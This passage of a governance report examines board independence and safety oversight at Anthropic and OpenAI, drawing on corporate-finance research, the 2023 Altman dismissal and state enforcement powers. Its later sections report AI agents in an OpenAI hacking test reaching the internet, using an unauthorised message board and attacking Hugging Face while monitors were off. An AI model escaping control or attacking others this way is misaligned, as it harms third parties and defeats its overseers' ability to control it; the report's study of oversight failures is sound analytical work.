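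Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee. She is Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, and either fact alone would otherwise disqualify her. She also chairs the board.

Her place on the committee adds little to the founders' formal power. They already control three seats, and the Trust can fill the other four without their votes. But the trustees work part-time and have other careers, and they may welcome a list of candidates drawn up by people who know the company. The people who write that list can influence the Trust's choices without having a vote in it.

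Nominating committees at listed companies often also recommend which directors should serve on each committee and review directors' conflicts of interest. If Anthropic's committee does the same, an executive helps decide who checks the company's safety work. Anthropic could avoid this problem and still get her advice by inviting her to meetings as a guest.

### Independent directors and the safety committee

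Hastings is Anthropic's lead independent director, a position that companies often create when an executive chairs the board. The lead independent director usually runs the outside directors' private meetings. His title implies that the board has found him independent. Dario and Daniela Amodei can't qualify as independent because both are executives.

Nasdaq's tests would probably not disqualify the other directors in office in early October. At Anthropic's present size, Narasimhan would fail the payment test only if Novartis spent billions of dollars a year on Anthropic's models. Neither Liddell's past work in government nor Spark Capital's investment in Anthropic is disqualifying.

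On the narrow reading, which excludes only employees and managers, four of those six directors were independent. On the broad reading, Razavi would not count as independent, because her firm profits when Anthropic's value rises. That leaves at most three, and fewer if any of them has a large personal stake in Anthropic or an employer that depends on it. Even three would not be a majority of a full board of seven, so Anthropic would meet the broad standard only if the trustees chose an independent director for the fourth seat.

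Narasimhan and Liddell sit on the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL. This arrangement avoids the problem of OpenAI's original Safety and Security Committee, where executives reviewed their own decisions, and gives both seats to directors from the Trust's side of the board. Narasimhan, a physician by training, runs a business that must prove to regulators that its products are safe before selling them. That experience is useful for judging test results, although neither man is an AI researcher.

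If one member of a two-person committee were ill or had a conflict, the other would have to work alone, and if they disagreed, neither could outvote the other. How much this matters depends on the committee's powers. California's memorandum lets OpenAI's SSC halt a release. KSL's account of the Anthropic filing mentions no such power for the safety and risk committee. If that committee only advises, the full board or management would decide on releases.

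Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer may have more influence over an ordinary release than either director. The officer shared release decisions with the chief executive under the October 2024 version of the company's safety policy. The committee members would need time and their own access to the testers to find a mistake in such a decision.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' objections

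Anthropic argues in its prospectus that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Without the Class F share, investors could elect three directors who wanted quicker profits. Founder control and the Trust together also make a hostile takeover difficult, which matters because Anthropic worries about authoritarian governments or other dangerous owners acquiring its models.

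This argument has some merit, because public shareholders who disliked a costly safety delay could sell their shares but could not replace the board. Seven people also share the founders' vote, so Dario Amodei cannot use it alone.

However, founders who are independent of investors can still have a large financial stake in the company's commercial success. At the first day's closing price of about $97, each founder's Class A holding was worth between $23 billion and $24 billion. A 2% fall in the share price would cost each of them almost half a billion dollars on paper. Their pledges to give most of the money away weaken the incentive to protect the share price, but the fifth that each founder may keep is still worth more than $4 billion, and a founder may also want the charitable share to grow.

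Critics doubt that the Trust can restrain the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, which is supposed to check the decisions of both groups. Class E gives employees a vote on certain matters, and many own shares or options.

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it explained that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. This was a safeguard against trustees who behaved badly or a design that failed, but shareholders could also use it against trustees who were doing their job. How easily they could do so depends on the size of the majority required and on whose votes count.

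In October, loops found no provision in Anthropic's existing charter for overriding the Trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent. loops therefore suspected that any override was in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. A separate voting agreement, which might have limited the Trust's choice of directors, was also not public. loops urged Anthropic to publish both. Without them, outsiders could see that the Trust had the power to elect four directors but not how freely it could use that power.

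Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone without its commitment to public benefit obtains the Class T share. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow provisions about the company's public benefit purpose. This would limit the damage, but a hostile holder could choose directors who interpreted the purpose loosely.

Another weakness is that the trustees may not get all the information they need. The Trust advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. According to loops, Anthropic had to tell the trustees in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But employees know about many dangers before they lead to a formal decision. If a test produced worrying results and staff decided the test was faulty, the trustees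 might never learn about the results.

The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a clearer right to information than Anthropic's trustees do, including access to OpenAI Group's board papers. A small staff of their own and regular private meetings with the people who test models could help Anthropic's trustees get similar information.

Mowshowitz also thought that the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four trustees' careers support him, since they have led organisations and advised governments, but none is mainly known for AI safety research. Paul Christiano, who is known for such research, was a trustee in 2023 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The trustees could answer this criticism with their choice for the fifth seat. They don't all need technical expertise, because their main task is to choose directors, but at least one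 should be able to recognise when an Anthropic researcher is avoiding a question.

### The listing so far

Before Anthropic's listing, Kahn (2026) warned in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that going public would put increasing pressure on the company's unusual structure. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed just above $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

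By December, Anthropic had been listed for less than a month, so few of Nasdaq's deadlines had arrived. Its audit committee must have a majority of independent members by about mid-February 2027 and only independent members by November.

The founders generally cannot sell their shares for up to a year after the offering. This prevents them from selling before bad news becomes public, but it also ties most of their wealth to Anthropic during the first year that its share price reacts to launches and delays. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

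Large suppliers and competitors have invested too. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. Amazon's and Google's stakes were each worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Class N shares let partners like these own much of Anthropic without voting on its directors, but the partners can still apply pressure through contracts for chips and computing.

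### Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX

Microsoft has the most conventional structure of the four other companies. It has no controlling shareholder, so Nasdaq's independence rules apply in full. Its board has given oversight of responsible AI to the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. The committee's members are outside directors, but they have to divide their time between AI and other subjects, such as sustainability.

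A director's tie to a company can fall outside Nasdaq's payment test, as one of Microsoft's AI deals shows. In March 2024, Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection AI about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and hired most of its staff. Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director, had co-founded Inflection. A co-founder who neither runs nor controls the company being paid can pass the test even if the payment is many times that company's normal revenue, so the board must use its own judgment about the director's independence.

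At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes. Alphabet has long classified John Doerr and Ram Shriram as independent directors, although both backed Google early and became very rich from its shares. Nasdaq's rules allow this, but on the broad reading of independence, neither would be independent in a decision that could affect Alphabet's share price.

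Alphabet's Audit and Compliance Committee oversees the company's main risks. In 2024 an investment firm, Trillium Asset Management, proposed adding AI to the committee's written duties. The board opposed the proposal, which failed. Page and Brin could have defeated it even if every other shareholder had supported it.

Meta, like Anthropic, is a controlled company, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of its votes. Hock Tan, chief executive of Broadcom, joined Meta's board in 2024 while Broadcom was helping Meta design AI chips. Broadcom's revenue was then more than $50 billion a year, so Meta could pay it about $2.5 billion annually before Tan automatically failed Nasdaq's independence test. A director with an interest in Meta's spending on chips would also have an interest in how fast Meta builds new models.

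Founder control can make it easier to ignore investors' warnings. The Straits Times reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised such issues at annual meetings. Zuckerberg could outvote those shareholders even if most other investors agreed with them.

In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission required Meta to set up a stronger committee, an independent privacy committee on its board. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, and Zuckerberg cannot remove them by himself. The order concerned privacy, not AI safety, but a similar rule at Anthropic would keep Daniela Amodei from helping to choose safety committee members.

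SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026. The Straits Times contrasted its concentration of power in Elon Musk with Anthropic's seven-founder vote. Four of Anthropic's founders could together block a colleague's plan. SpaceX has no comparable group that a director could turn to for support in opposing Musk.

SpaceX also moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Delaware's cases on how friendship and gratitude affect a director's independence do not govern its board. xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation the same year. Anthropic's corporate form requires its directors to weigh the company's public purpose against profit, but xAI's no longer does.

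## Do independent directors oversee better?

Research on ordinary companies suggests that adding independent directors does little by itself to improve results. Independent directors help more when they can easily get information about the company, and they are slower to discipline a chief executive they have personal ties to. There are too few AI developers, and their boards' powers over safety are too new, for a comparable study. The closest evidence is OpenAI's record. Its directors dismissed the chief executive in 2023 but reversed the decision within days. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has delayed models but did not prevent the Hugging Face attack.

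### Independence and financial results

Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black (2002), in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, studied 934 large US companies. They measured how independent each board was in the early 1990s by subtracting its share of insiders from its share of independent directors, then compared this with about ten years of profits, share returns and market values. Companies with more independent boards did no better than others. Unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but Bhagat and Black found no evidence that this helped.

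Companies add independent directors in bad times, so a board may look ineffective when its company was in trouble before the directors arrived. Other researchers have therefore looked for cases where boards changed for reasons unrelated to the company's results.

*The Value of Independent Directors* (2010), by Bang Dang Nguyen and Kasper Meisner Nielsen, examined how share prices responded when directors of US companies died suddenly between 1994 and 2007. After the death of an independent director, the company's share price fell by 0.85% on average. Investors evidently thought these directors were useful, but share prices measure only their value to shareholders.

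Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas (2010), in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, studied what happened when the audit committee rules of the early 2000s forced some companies to appoint more outside directors. On average, the new directors made little difference to performance, but performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily understand and worsened at companies that were hard to understand. The researchers measured how easy a company was to understand by how many financial analysts followed it, how much the analysts' forecasts differed and how wrong the forecasts were.

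AI developers are hard for outsiders to understand because the most important facts about a new model may be in unpublished tests, and experts can disagree about what the tests mean. The study therefore gives a reason to doubt that replacing insiders with outsiders will improve oversight if the outsiders' access to information stays the same. It measured financial performance, though, so it doesn't show that outside directors make AI models less safe.

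Independence can even reduce the information a board gets. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira explain why with a mathematical model in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). A chief executive who tells the board more receives better advice, but also gives the directors more grounds to interfere. He loses more by being open with a tougher board, so he may tell an independent board less than a friendly one. A safety committee can avoid this problem if it has sources of information that the chief executive does not control.

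### Personal ties to the chief executive

Studies of how boards treat chief executives have found clearer benefits from independence. Lixiong Guo and Ronald Masulis's *Board Structure and Monitoring* (2015) compared companies that had to change their boards under the 2003 exchange rules with companies that already complied. Those forced to change became more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor results. A fully independent nominating committee had the same effect even where the board already had an independent majority. That finding counts against Anthropic's decision to put its president on its nominating committee, although the effect was strongest where the chief executive had been a member, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is not on the committee.

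The exchange tests miss many friendships, as Delaware's courts have recognised. In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim tried to measure this gap at the 100 largest US companies from 1996 to 2005. They treated a director as socially tied to the chief executive if the two shared at least two things, such as a university, a home region, military service or an industry. By the usual tests, 87% of boards were independent, but only 62% were still independent after counting social ties as well. Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less and linked pay and dismissal more closely to performance.

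*Co-opted Boards* (Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen, 2014) uses a simpler measure, the share of directors who joined a board after its chief executive took office, on the theory that such directors may feel they owe the chief executive their seats. These directors made up nearly half of the average board. Where their share was larger, boards paid chief executives more and were less likely to dismiss them for poor results. The number of independent directors who had joined before the chief executive took office was a better indicator of how closely a board oversaw the chief executive than the total number of independent directors.

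Sam Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019, and seven of OpenAI Group's nine directors (78%) joined later. Adam D'Angelo is the only outside director who joined before Altman took the job, so he passes this test, but he fails the broad reading of California's clause because his company is an OpenAI customer. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman pass the broad reading but fail this test because they joined after 2019.

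The measure can mislead in individual cases. Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021, two years after Sam Altman became chief executive, but she voted to dismiss him. The measure is also almost useless for assessing Anthropic, because one of its founders is still chief executive, and at such companies nearly every outside director joined after the chief executive did.

### Risk managers in banks

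Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) addressed disaster prevention more directly in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They scored about 70 large US banking groups on the strength of their risk management from 1995 to 2010. A group scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive with pay close to the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee met often and had an outside member with banking experience.

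Groups with high scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. They also earned better returns. The score mostly reflects the rank and pay of the risk officer, who is an employee, so the study is better evidence for a powerful risk officer than for independent directors. Cautious banks may also have both hired strong risk officers and made safer loans, so the officers may explain only part of the difference.

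OpenAI's head of safety systems, whose job is comparable to that of a bank's chief risk officer, announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack, as Not For Private Gain noted in its September report. The timing doesn't show that he left over a dispute or that he would have prevented the attack. But a bank that lost its chief risk officer would normally have to tell its board's risk committee how it planned to replace that person, and the SSC has as much interest in who does this job at OpenAI.

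### What carries over to safety decisions

Thousands of companies report profits every three months. Serious AI accidents are much rarer, so researchers, and any regulator waiting for statistical proof, could need decades of data to detect even a large benefit from better boards. Suppose five of ten developers have boards that halve the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 5%. Over ten years, those five should have about two or three incidents between them, and the rest should have about five. Yet there is a 22% chance that the better-governed group would have at least as many incidents as the other.

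Incident counts can also mislead. A developer that monitors its models closely will discover more escapes than one that does not, so it may appear more dangerous. A cautious board may receive no credit, because nobody can observe the accident that a delay prevented. Companies often strengthen their boards after a failure, as Boeing did in 2019, so a comparison could link safety committees to accidents that happened before the committees existed.

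The studies' measures of success do not suit safety decisions either. If a board delays a dangerous model and the company loses customers to a competitor, a study of profits would count the delay as a failure. Lower pay for the chief executive suggests a tougher board, but not necessarily one that understands a model's risks.

The findings about people are more likely to apply to safety oversight. A director who hesitates to cut a friend's pay will probably also hesitate to accuse him of hiding a test result. The findings about information should apply too, because a director can't respond to a danger that nobody has reported. This is a reason to examine what a safety committee asked for, what it received and what it did next, some of which is public for OpenAI.

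### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The outside directors were D'Angelo; Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three other outside directors had left earlier that year, so the remaining outsiders held only half the seats and needed Sutskever's vote to remove Altman. Sutskever testified in 2026 that by November 2023 he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

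On 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in TIME, *Why Sam Altman Is Leaving OpenAI's Safety Committee*) but gave no examples. Brockman resigned from the company. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, backed Altman, and hundreds of employees demanded his return (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*). Altman was chief executive again within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

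Toner and McCauley explained their vote in *The Economist* in May 2024. They wrote that senior employees had privately raised grave concerns about Altman, and that his behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and safety procedures. They concluded that a company under pressure to make a profit cannot reliably regulate itself, and warned that without outside oversight "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable".

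Toner gave details in an interview on *The TED AI Show* the same month. She said that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also defended the secrecy of the dismissal, saying the directors believed Altman would do everything he could to stop them if he suspected anything.

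Taylor and Summers rejected these claims in *The Economist* within days. They pointed out that ChatGPT had begun as a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. They wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact with the company. They also relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which they said had rejected the idea that a safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman.

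### The WilmerHale review

A special committee of OpenAI's new board hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. The public has seen only the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board removed him because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

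WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without holding a full inquiry, warning important people or letting Altman answer their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to calm problems among managers and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

According to the summary, WilmerHale concluded that the former directors' public statement accurately described their reasons, so it did not find that they had used candour as a pretext. But the summary contains no finding that Altman misled them. It also leaves out what caused the loss of trust, as Gerut noted.

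Toner and McCauley were defending their own vote, after which they lost their board seats. Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the review, and they had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. If WilmerHale had found the dismissal justified, Taylor and Summers would have had to consider dismissing him again. These interests don't make either account false, but they make the unpublished evidence more important.

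More of that evidence emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit in 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told Altman in court that Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and the former technology chief Mira Murati had all testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it, The Mendocino Voice reported. Former directors and an employee also testified that they had raised concerns about safety processes as OpenAI became more commercial, according to Courthouse News.

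A loss of trust can be a safety problem even if no particular product is dangerous. Molo claimed that Altman had released a model called GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified for Musk that a board could not accept such conduct, if it had happened. Even if the model had proved harmless, the directors would have learned from such conduct that they could not rely on the chief executive's account of the next review. WilmerHale may therefore be right that safety concerns did not prompt the dismissal, and Toner and McCauley may also be right that safety oversight had stopped working.

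### What the 2023 board lacked

OpenAI's board was independent enough to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, which few boards do without pressure from investors. None of the three outside directors worked for Altman or held OpenAI shares. The board's difficulties came mostly from weaknesses other than a lack of independence.

One was poor information. Much of what the directors knew came from Altman, whom they no longer believed, and from employees who took a risk by speaking to them. They had no staff to check the employees' complaints, so they had to either act on incomplete evidence or start an inquiry that Altman would soon have discovered. A board with its own lawyer, a confidential way for employees to report concerns and regular private meetings with senior staff could have built a record over months without alerting anyone.

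The directors also lacked support outside the boardroom. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter in which they threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Many employees expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. An ordinary board in dispute with its chief executive can appeal to shareholders, but OpenAI's nonprofit had none, and the company's largest investor wanted Altman back. The directors might have won over some staff by publishing specific examples, but they hadn't prepared any.

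More independence would not have solved these problems. Employees could still have left if there had been six outsiders instead of three, with the same evidence and the same silence about their reasons. A larger outside majority might have helped earlier, though, by letting the board investigate without Sutskever's support.

The anonymous hotline that OpenAI opened in 2024 addresses part of the information problem. It is harder to judge whether the present directors could survive a confrontation like the one in 2023. The OpenAI Foundation now has clear legal power to replace OpenAI Group's directors, but employees and investors have much more money at stake than they did then.

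### The SSC's delays

The best evidence that OpenAI's current arrangements can restrain the company is testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee. He said on 12 May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for data before a final review had caused other delays, and that it had met no pushback.

Kolter's sworn testimony shows that the SSC does more than receive presentations. Because of it, Not For Private Gain, usually a severe critic, rated OpenAI compliant with the agreements' provision on the committee's power to halt releases. The requests for data are at least as informative as the two formal delays, because they mean that members noticed gaps in what the staff had given them and that OpenAI waited while the staff filled them.

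The number of delays is a poor measure of the committee's quality. A committee might ask for only two because the company's own staff had already held back every other doubtful model, or because it failed to notice problems with ten more. The length of a delay also matters, since three days sets a company back far less than three months. The lack of pushback from executives could mean that they respect the SSC, or that it has never asked for anything they strongly opposed.

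OpenAI could answer many of these questions without revealing trade secrets. It could publish how many models the SSC reviewed each year, how many it delayed and for how long, and whether its concerns were about dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards or missing tests. It could also state whether any model changed as a result, since a delay that led to a repaired safeguard is much better evidence of oversight than one that ended without changes.

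OpenAI has since slowed down on a larger scale. In November 2026 it wrote that it had paused some internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If the SSC asked for either step, that would be stronger evidence of the committee's influence than Kolter's testimony. If managers made the decisions on their own, the credit belongs to them or to the public pressure on the company after the summer.

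### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test of their full hacking ability, for which OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards.

The attack followed weeks of warning signs. By coincidence, the agents began using an unauthorised message board on the day Kolter testified. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reported that the agents had reached the internet by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

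The table sets these events beside what OpenAI has disclosed about the SSC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI | Publicly known role of the SSC |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet, and an internal team notices | None |
| 27 June | Responders link suspicious activity to an evaluation but let it continue | None |
| 4–7 July | Agents crash a server; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing | None |
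| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face | Receives regular briefings on new controls |
| 24 July | OpenAI promises a technical report | Oversees the company's review |
| 28 July | OpenAI updates its account of the attack | Due to examine the completed review |

OpenAI has not said when it first told the SSC about the attack. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 21 July announcement that it was "regularly briefing" the SSC, so the members knew by then, eight weeks after an internal team saw the agents on the internet. Fortune (2026) quoted the company's statement three days later that the SSC was overseeing the review.

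The public evidence doesn't establish whether anyone told the SSC about the escape in May. If nobody did, the main failure was that the committee wasn't informed. If the committee knew and accepted the staff's assurances, its members may have lacked judgment, expertise or willingness to challenge the company.

The committee's routine may also have left a gap in oversight. Kolter described final reviews of models before release, but OpenAI said the most capable model involved in the attack was a research prototype it never meant to release. A committee that reviews models only before release might not examine such a prototype, although this one was already dangerous enough to attack another company. The SSC's powers under the California memorandum cover OpenAI's safety and security practices generally, so it could have asked about internal tests.

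Executives may not have known about the attack itself in time to report it. In its July announcement, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the unusual activity. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it, days after the attack. OpenAI's usual monitors of the models' reasoning were not running on these tests, so they produced no alert for anyone to pass on.

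California's complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants and alleges that the company tested dangerous models "without proper oversight". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed an internal culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that it had investigated openly, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards, and that the state was singling it out for a problem every large developer has found. No court has yet tested the allegations.

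The SSC was a reasonable choice to oversee the company's review, because its members had not run the tests. But they were badly placed to judge whether they should have learned of the danger sooner. The OpenAI Foundation could have asked someone outside the board to examine what the committee knew and publish the findings.

### The SSC's staff and sources of information

Kolter confirmed at the trial that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires a few months earlier. The hires it announced in March 2026 were mainly for grants and general operations. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads its programme on society's resilience to AI, and Jacob Trefethen leads its work on health. By September the Foundation still had no chief executive and no known oversight staff, and Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to provide people and resources.

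The SSC needs staff partly because it could receive too much information as well as too little. California's attorney general claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, The Vanguard USA reported. Part-time directors could not investigate 80 incidents themselves, so without help they would have to let managers choose which ones deserved attention. A small team could read every report, look for patterns and bring the worst cases to the committee. Ten people at $1 million each a year would cost 1% of the $1 billion the Foundation planned to spend in the year from March 2026.

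The committee also needs employees who are willing to speak. OpenAI dismissed three safety staff around the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack.

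Outsiders cannot tell which account is correct. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it could not publish without revealing confidential information or violating employees' privacy. But the three wrote in a joint letter that the dismissals had left current employees "afraid to speak". If so, the SSC could lose information even if every dismissal was justified. The committee could reduce the damage by reviewing the evidence itself and telling staff whether it agreed with the dismissals. Staff would trust its judgment more than management's, because none of its members works for the company.

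The dismissed employees feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR, but the work continued. In November the company gave METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce access to its internal systems, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Apollo will test whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that assessors can, depending on the task, use unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems and talk to the researchers responsible.

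These organisations could give the SSC the kind of information an outside auditor gives an audit committee. But OpenAI chose them, and an organisation that wants to keep its access may be reluctant to embarrass the company. The SSC would learn most from them if it received their draft findings at the same time as management.

Paul Christiano joined the SSC in September, giving it two AI researchers who can question such findings in detail, but the *OpenAI Report Card* suggested that his appointment was partly public relations after the attack.

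## Who can enforce independence rules?

Suppose OpenAI Group's board decides that the chief executive of a software firm is an independent director, although her firm spends a third of its revenue on OpenAI's models. She is the fifth independent director on a board of nine, so the board breaks the October 2025 agreements if she does not qualify. A campaign group that disagrees with the decision cannot make the board reconsider and probably cannot sue. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can sue, but they would first have to learn about her firm's contract and then persuade a judge to overrule a decision that the agreements left to the board.

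### What the attorneys general can do

California's memorandum does not require OpenAI to tell the state that the board has cleared a director, but the state can ask. Paragraph 18 requires senior OpenAI Group staff to be available to meet the California Attorney General's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available twice a year. An official who had heard about the software contract could raise it at one of these meetings. Not For Private Gain found no public information about how often the meetings happen or what they cover.

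OpenAI must also give the state 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission, a cut in the Foundation's rights over the board, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The requirement does not cover new directors, independence determinations or contracts with directors' companies. It also does not cover ordinary supply contracts with companies in which directors hold shares. For example, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the agreements, and both Sam Altman and Adam D'Angelo hold shares in Cerebras.

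The state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review those four events. If the state wanted accountants to determine how much the software firm depended on OpenAI, it would have to pay them itself.

California has stronger powers outside the memorandum. In late September 2026, it served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI as part of its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and other incidents (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). That subpoena concerned the behaviour of AI models, but the state can also investigate charities operating in California and could use a similar demand to obtain the board's minutes on independence.

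If talks failed, the dispute would go to the San Francisco Superior Court under paragraph 24. The judge would probably not decide from scratch whether the director was independent, because the clause refers to the board's determination. But California courts generally expect anyone with discretion under a contract to use it in good faith. The state would have a strong case if the board had never looked at the software contract, or if directors with similar ties had cleared one another without discussion. Its case would be weak if directors with no such ties had studied the payments and recorded their reasons, even if the attorney general disagreed with them.

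The choice of defendant is also awkward, because the memorandum's only parties are the attorney general and the Foundation, but OpenAI Group's board decides which directors are independent. A judge might find it simpler to order the Foundation to appoint another independent director than to order OpenAI Group's board to reverse its decision. The memorandum sets no fine and no deadline for correcting a breach, and it does not cancel votes that a wrongly classified director has already cast.

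In theory, California could go further and challenge the restructuring itself. Its promise not to object depended on OpenAI's statements to it being accurate, and paragraph 28 reserves all its rights. But investors have since bought shares on the new terms, and a court would be unlikely to undo the restructuring over one director. The state is more likely to negotiate her replacement.

Delaware's attorney general has a separate route to enforcement because she represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice says OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Not For Private Gain argues that either attorney general could intervene if the Foundation's directors appointed, or failed to remove, OpenAI Group directors who undermined the mission. Such a case would depend on proof that the Foundation's own directors had neglected their duties, not on the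 definition of independence, and one disputed contract would rarely be enough.

California has shown that it will sue OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state filed a lawsuit in November 2026 claiming public nuisance and unfair competition. Neither claim requires a judge to interpret the independence clause. But in the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta also accused OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. If misleading public statements can create liability, OpenAI takes some risk when it calls directors independent without checking whether they are.

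A settlement could do more for independence than a verdict. Meta's independent privacy committee came from a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In a settlement with OpenAI, California could similarly ask the company to publish its independence determinations or give the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) its own staff. The FTC could also seek such terms. It demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

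### Shareholders, the Foundation and the public

Shareholders are not parties to the agreements, so they would struggle to enforce the independence requirement directly unless OpenAI Group has repeated it in its charter or bylaws. They could instead sue over the directors' actions, for example by claiming that the board had wrongly balanced profit against the company's public purpose. Delaware allows such a suit only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the shares. At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*, 2% of OpenAI Group is worth about $25 billion. If the company were listed, shares worth $2 million would be enough.

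Shareholders can get information more easily. Since March 2025, Delaware's inspection statute has listed directors' independence questionnaires among the records that a shareholder with a proper purpose can request. Directors use these forms to report their jobs, investments and family ties, so the software executive's answers would show whether she had told the board about her firm's contract. But private companies often ask employees and investors to waive inspection rights, and a company can require the shareholder to keep the documents confidential.

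Shareholders may also not want to complain. If a customer's chief executive sits on the board and votes for an early release, the share price could rise. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls shareholders' right to sue over a company's public purpose a "hollow remedy", because most of the harm from AI falls on other people.

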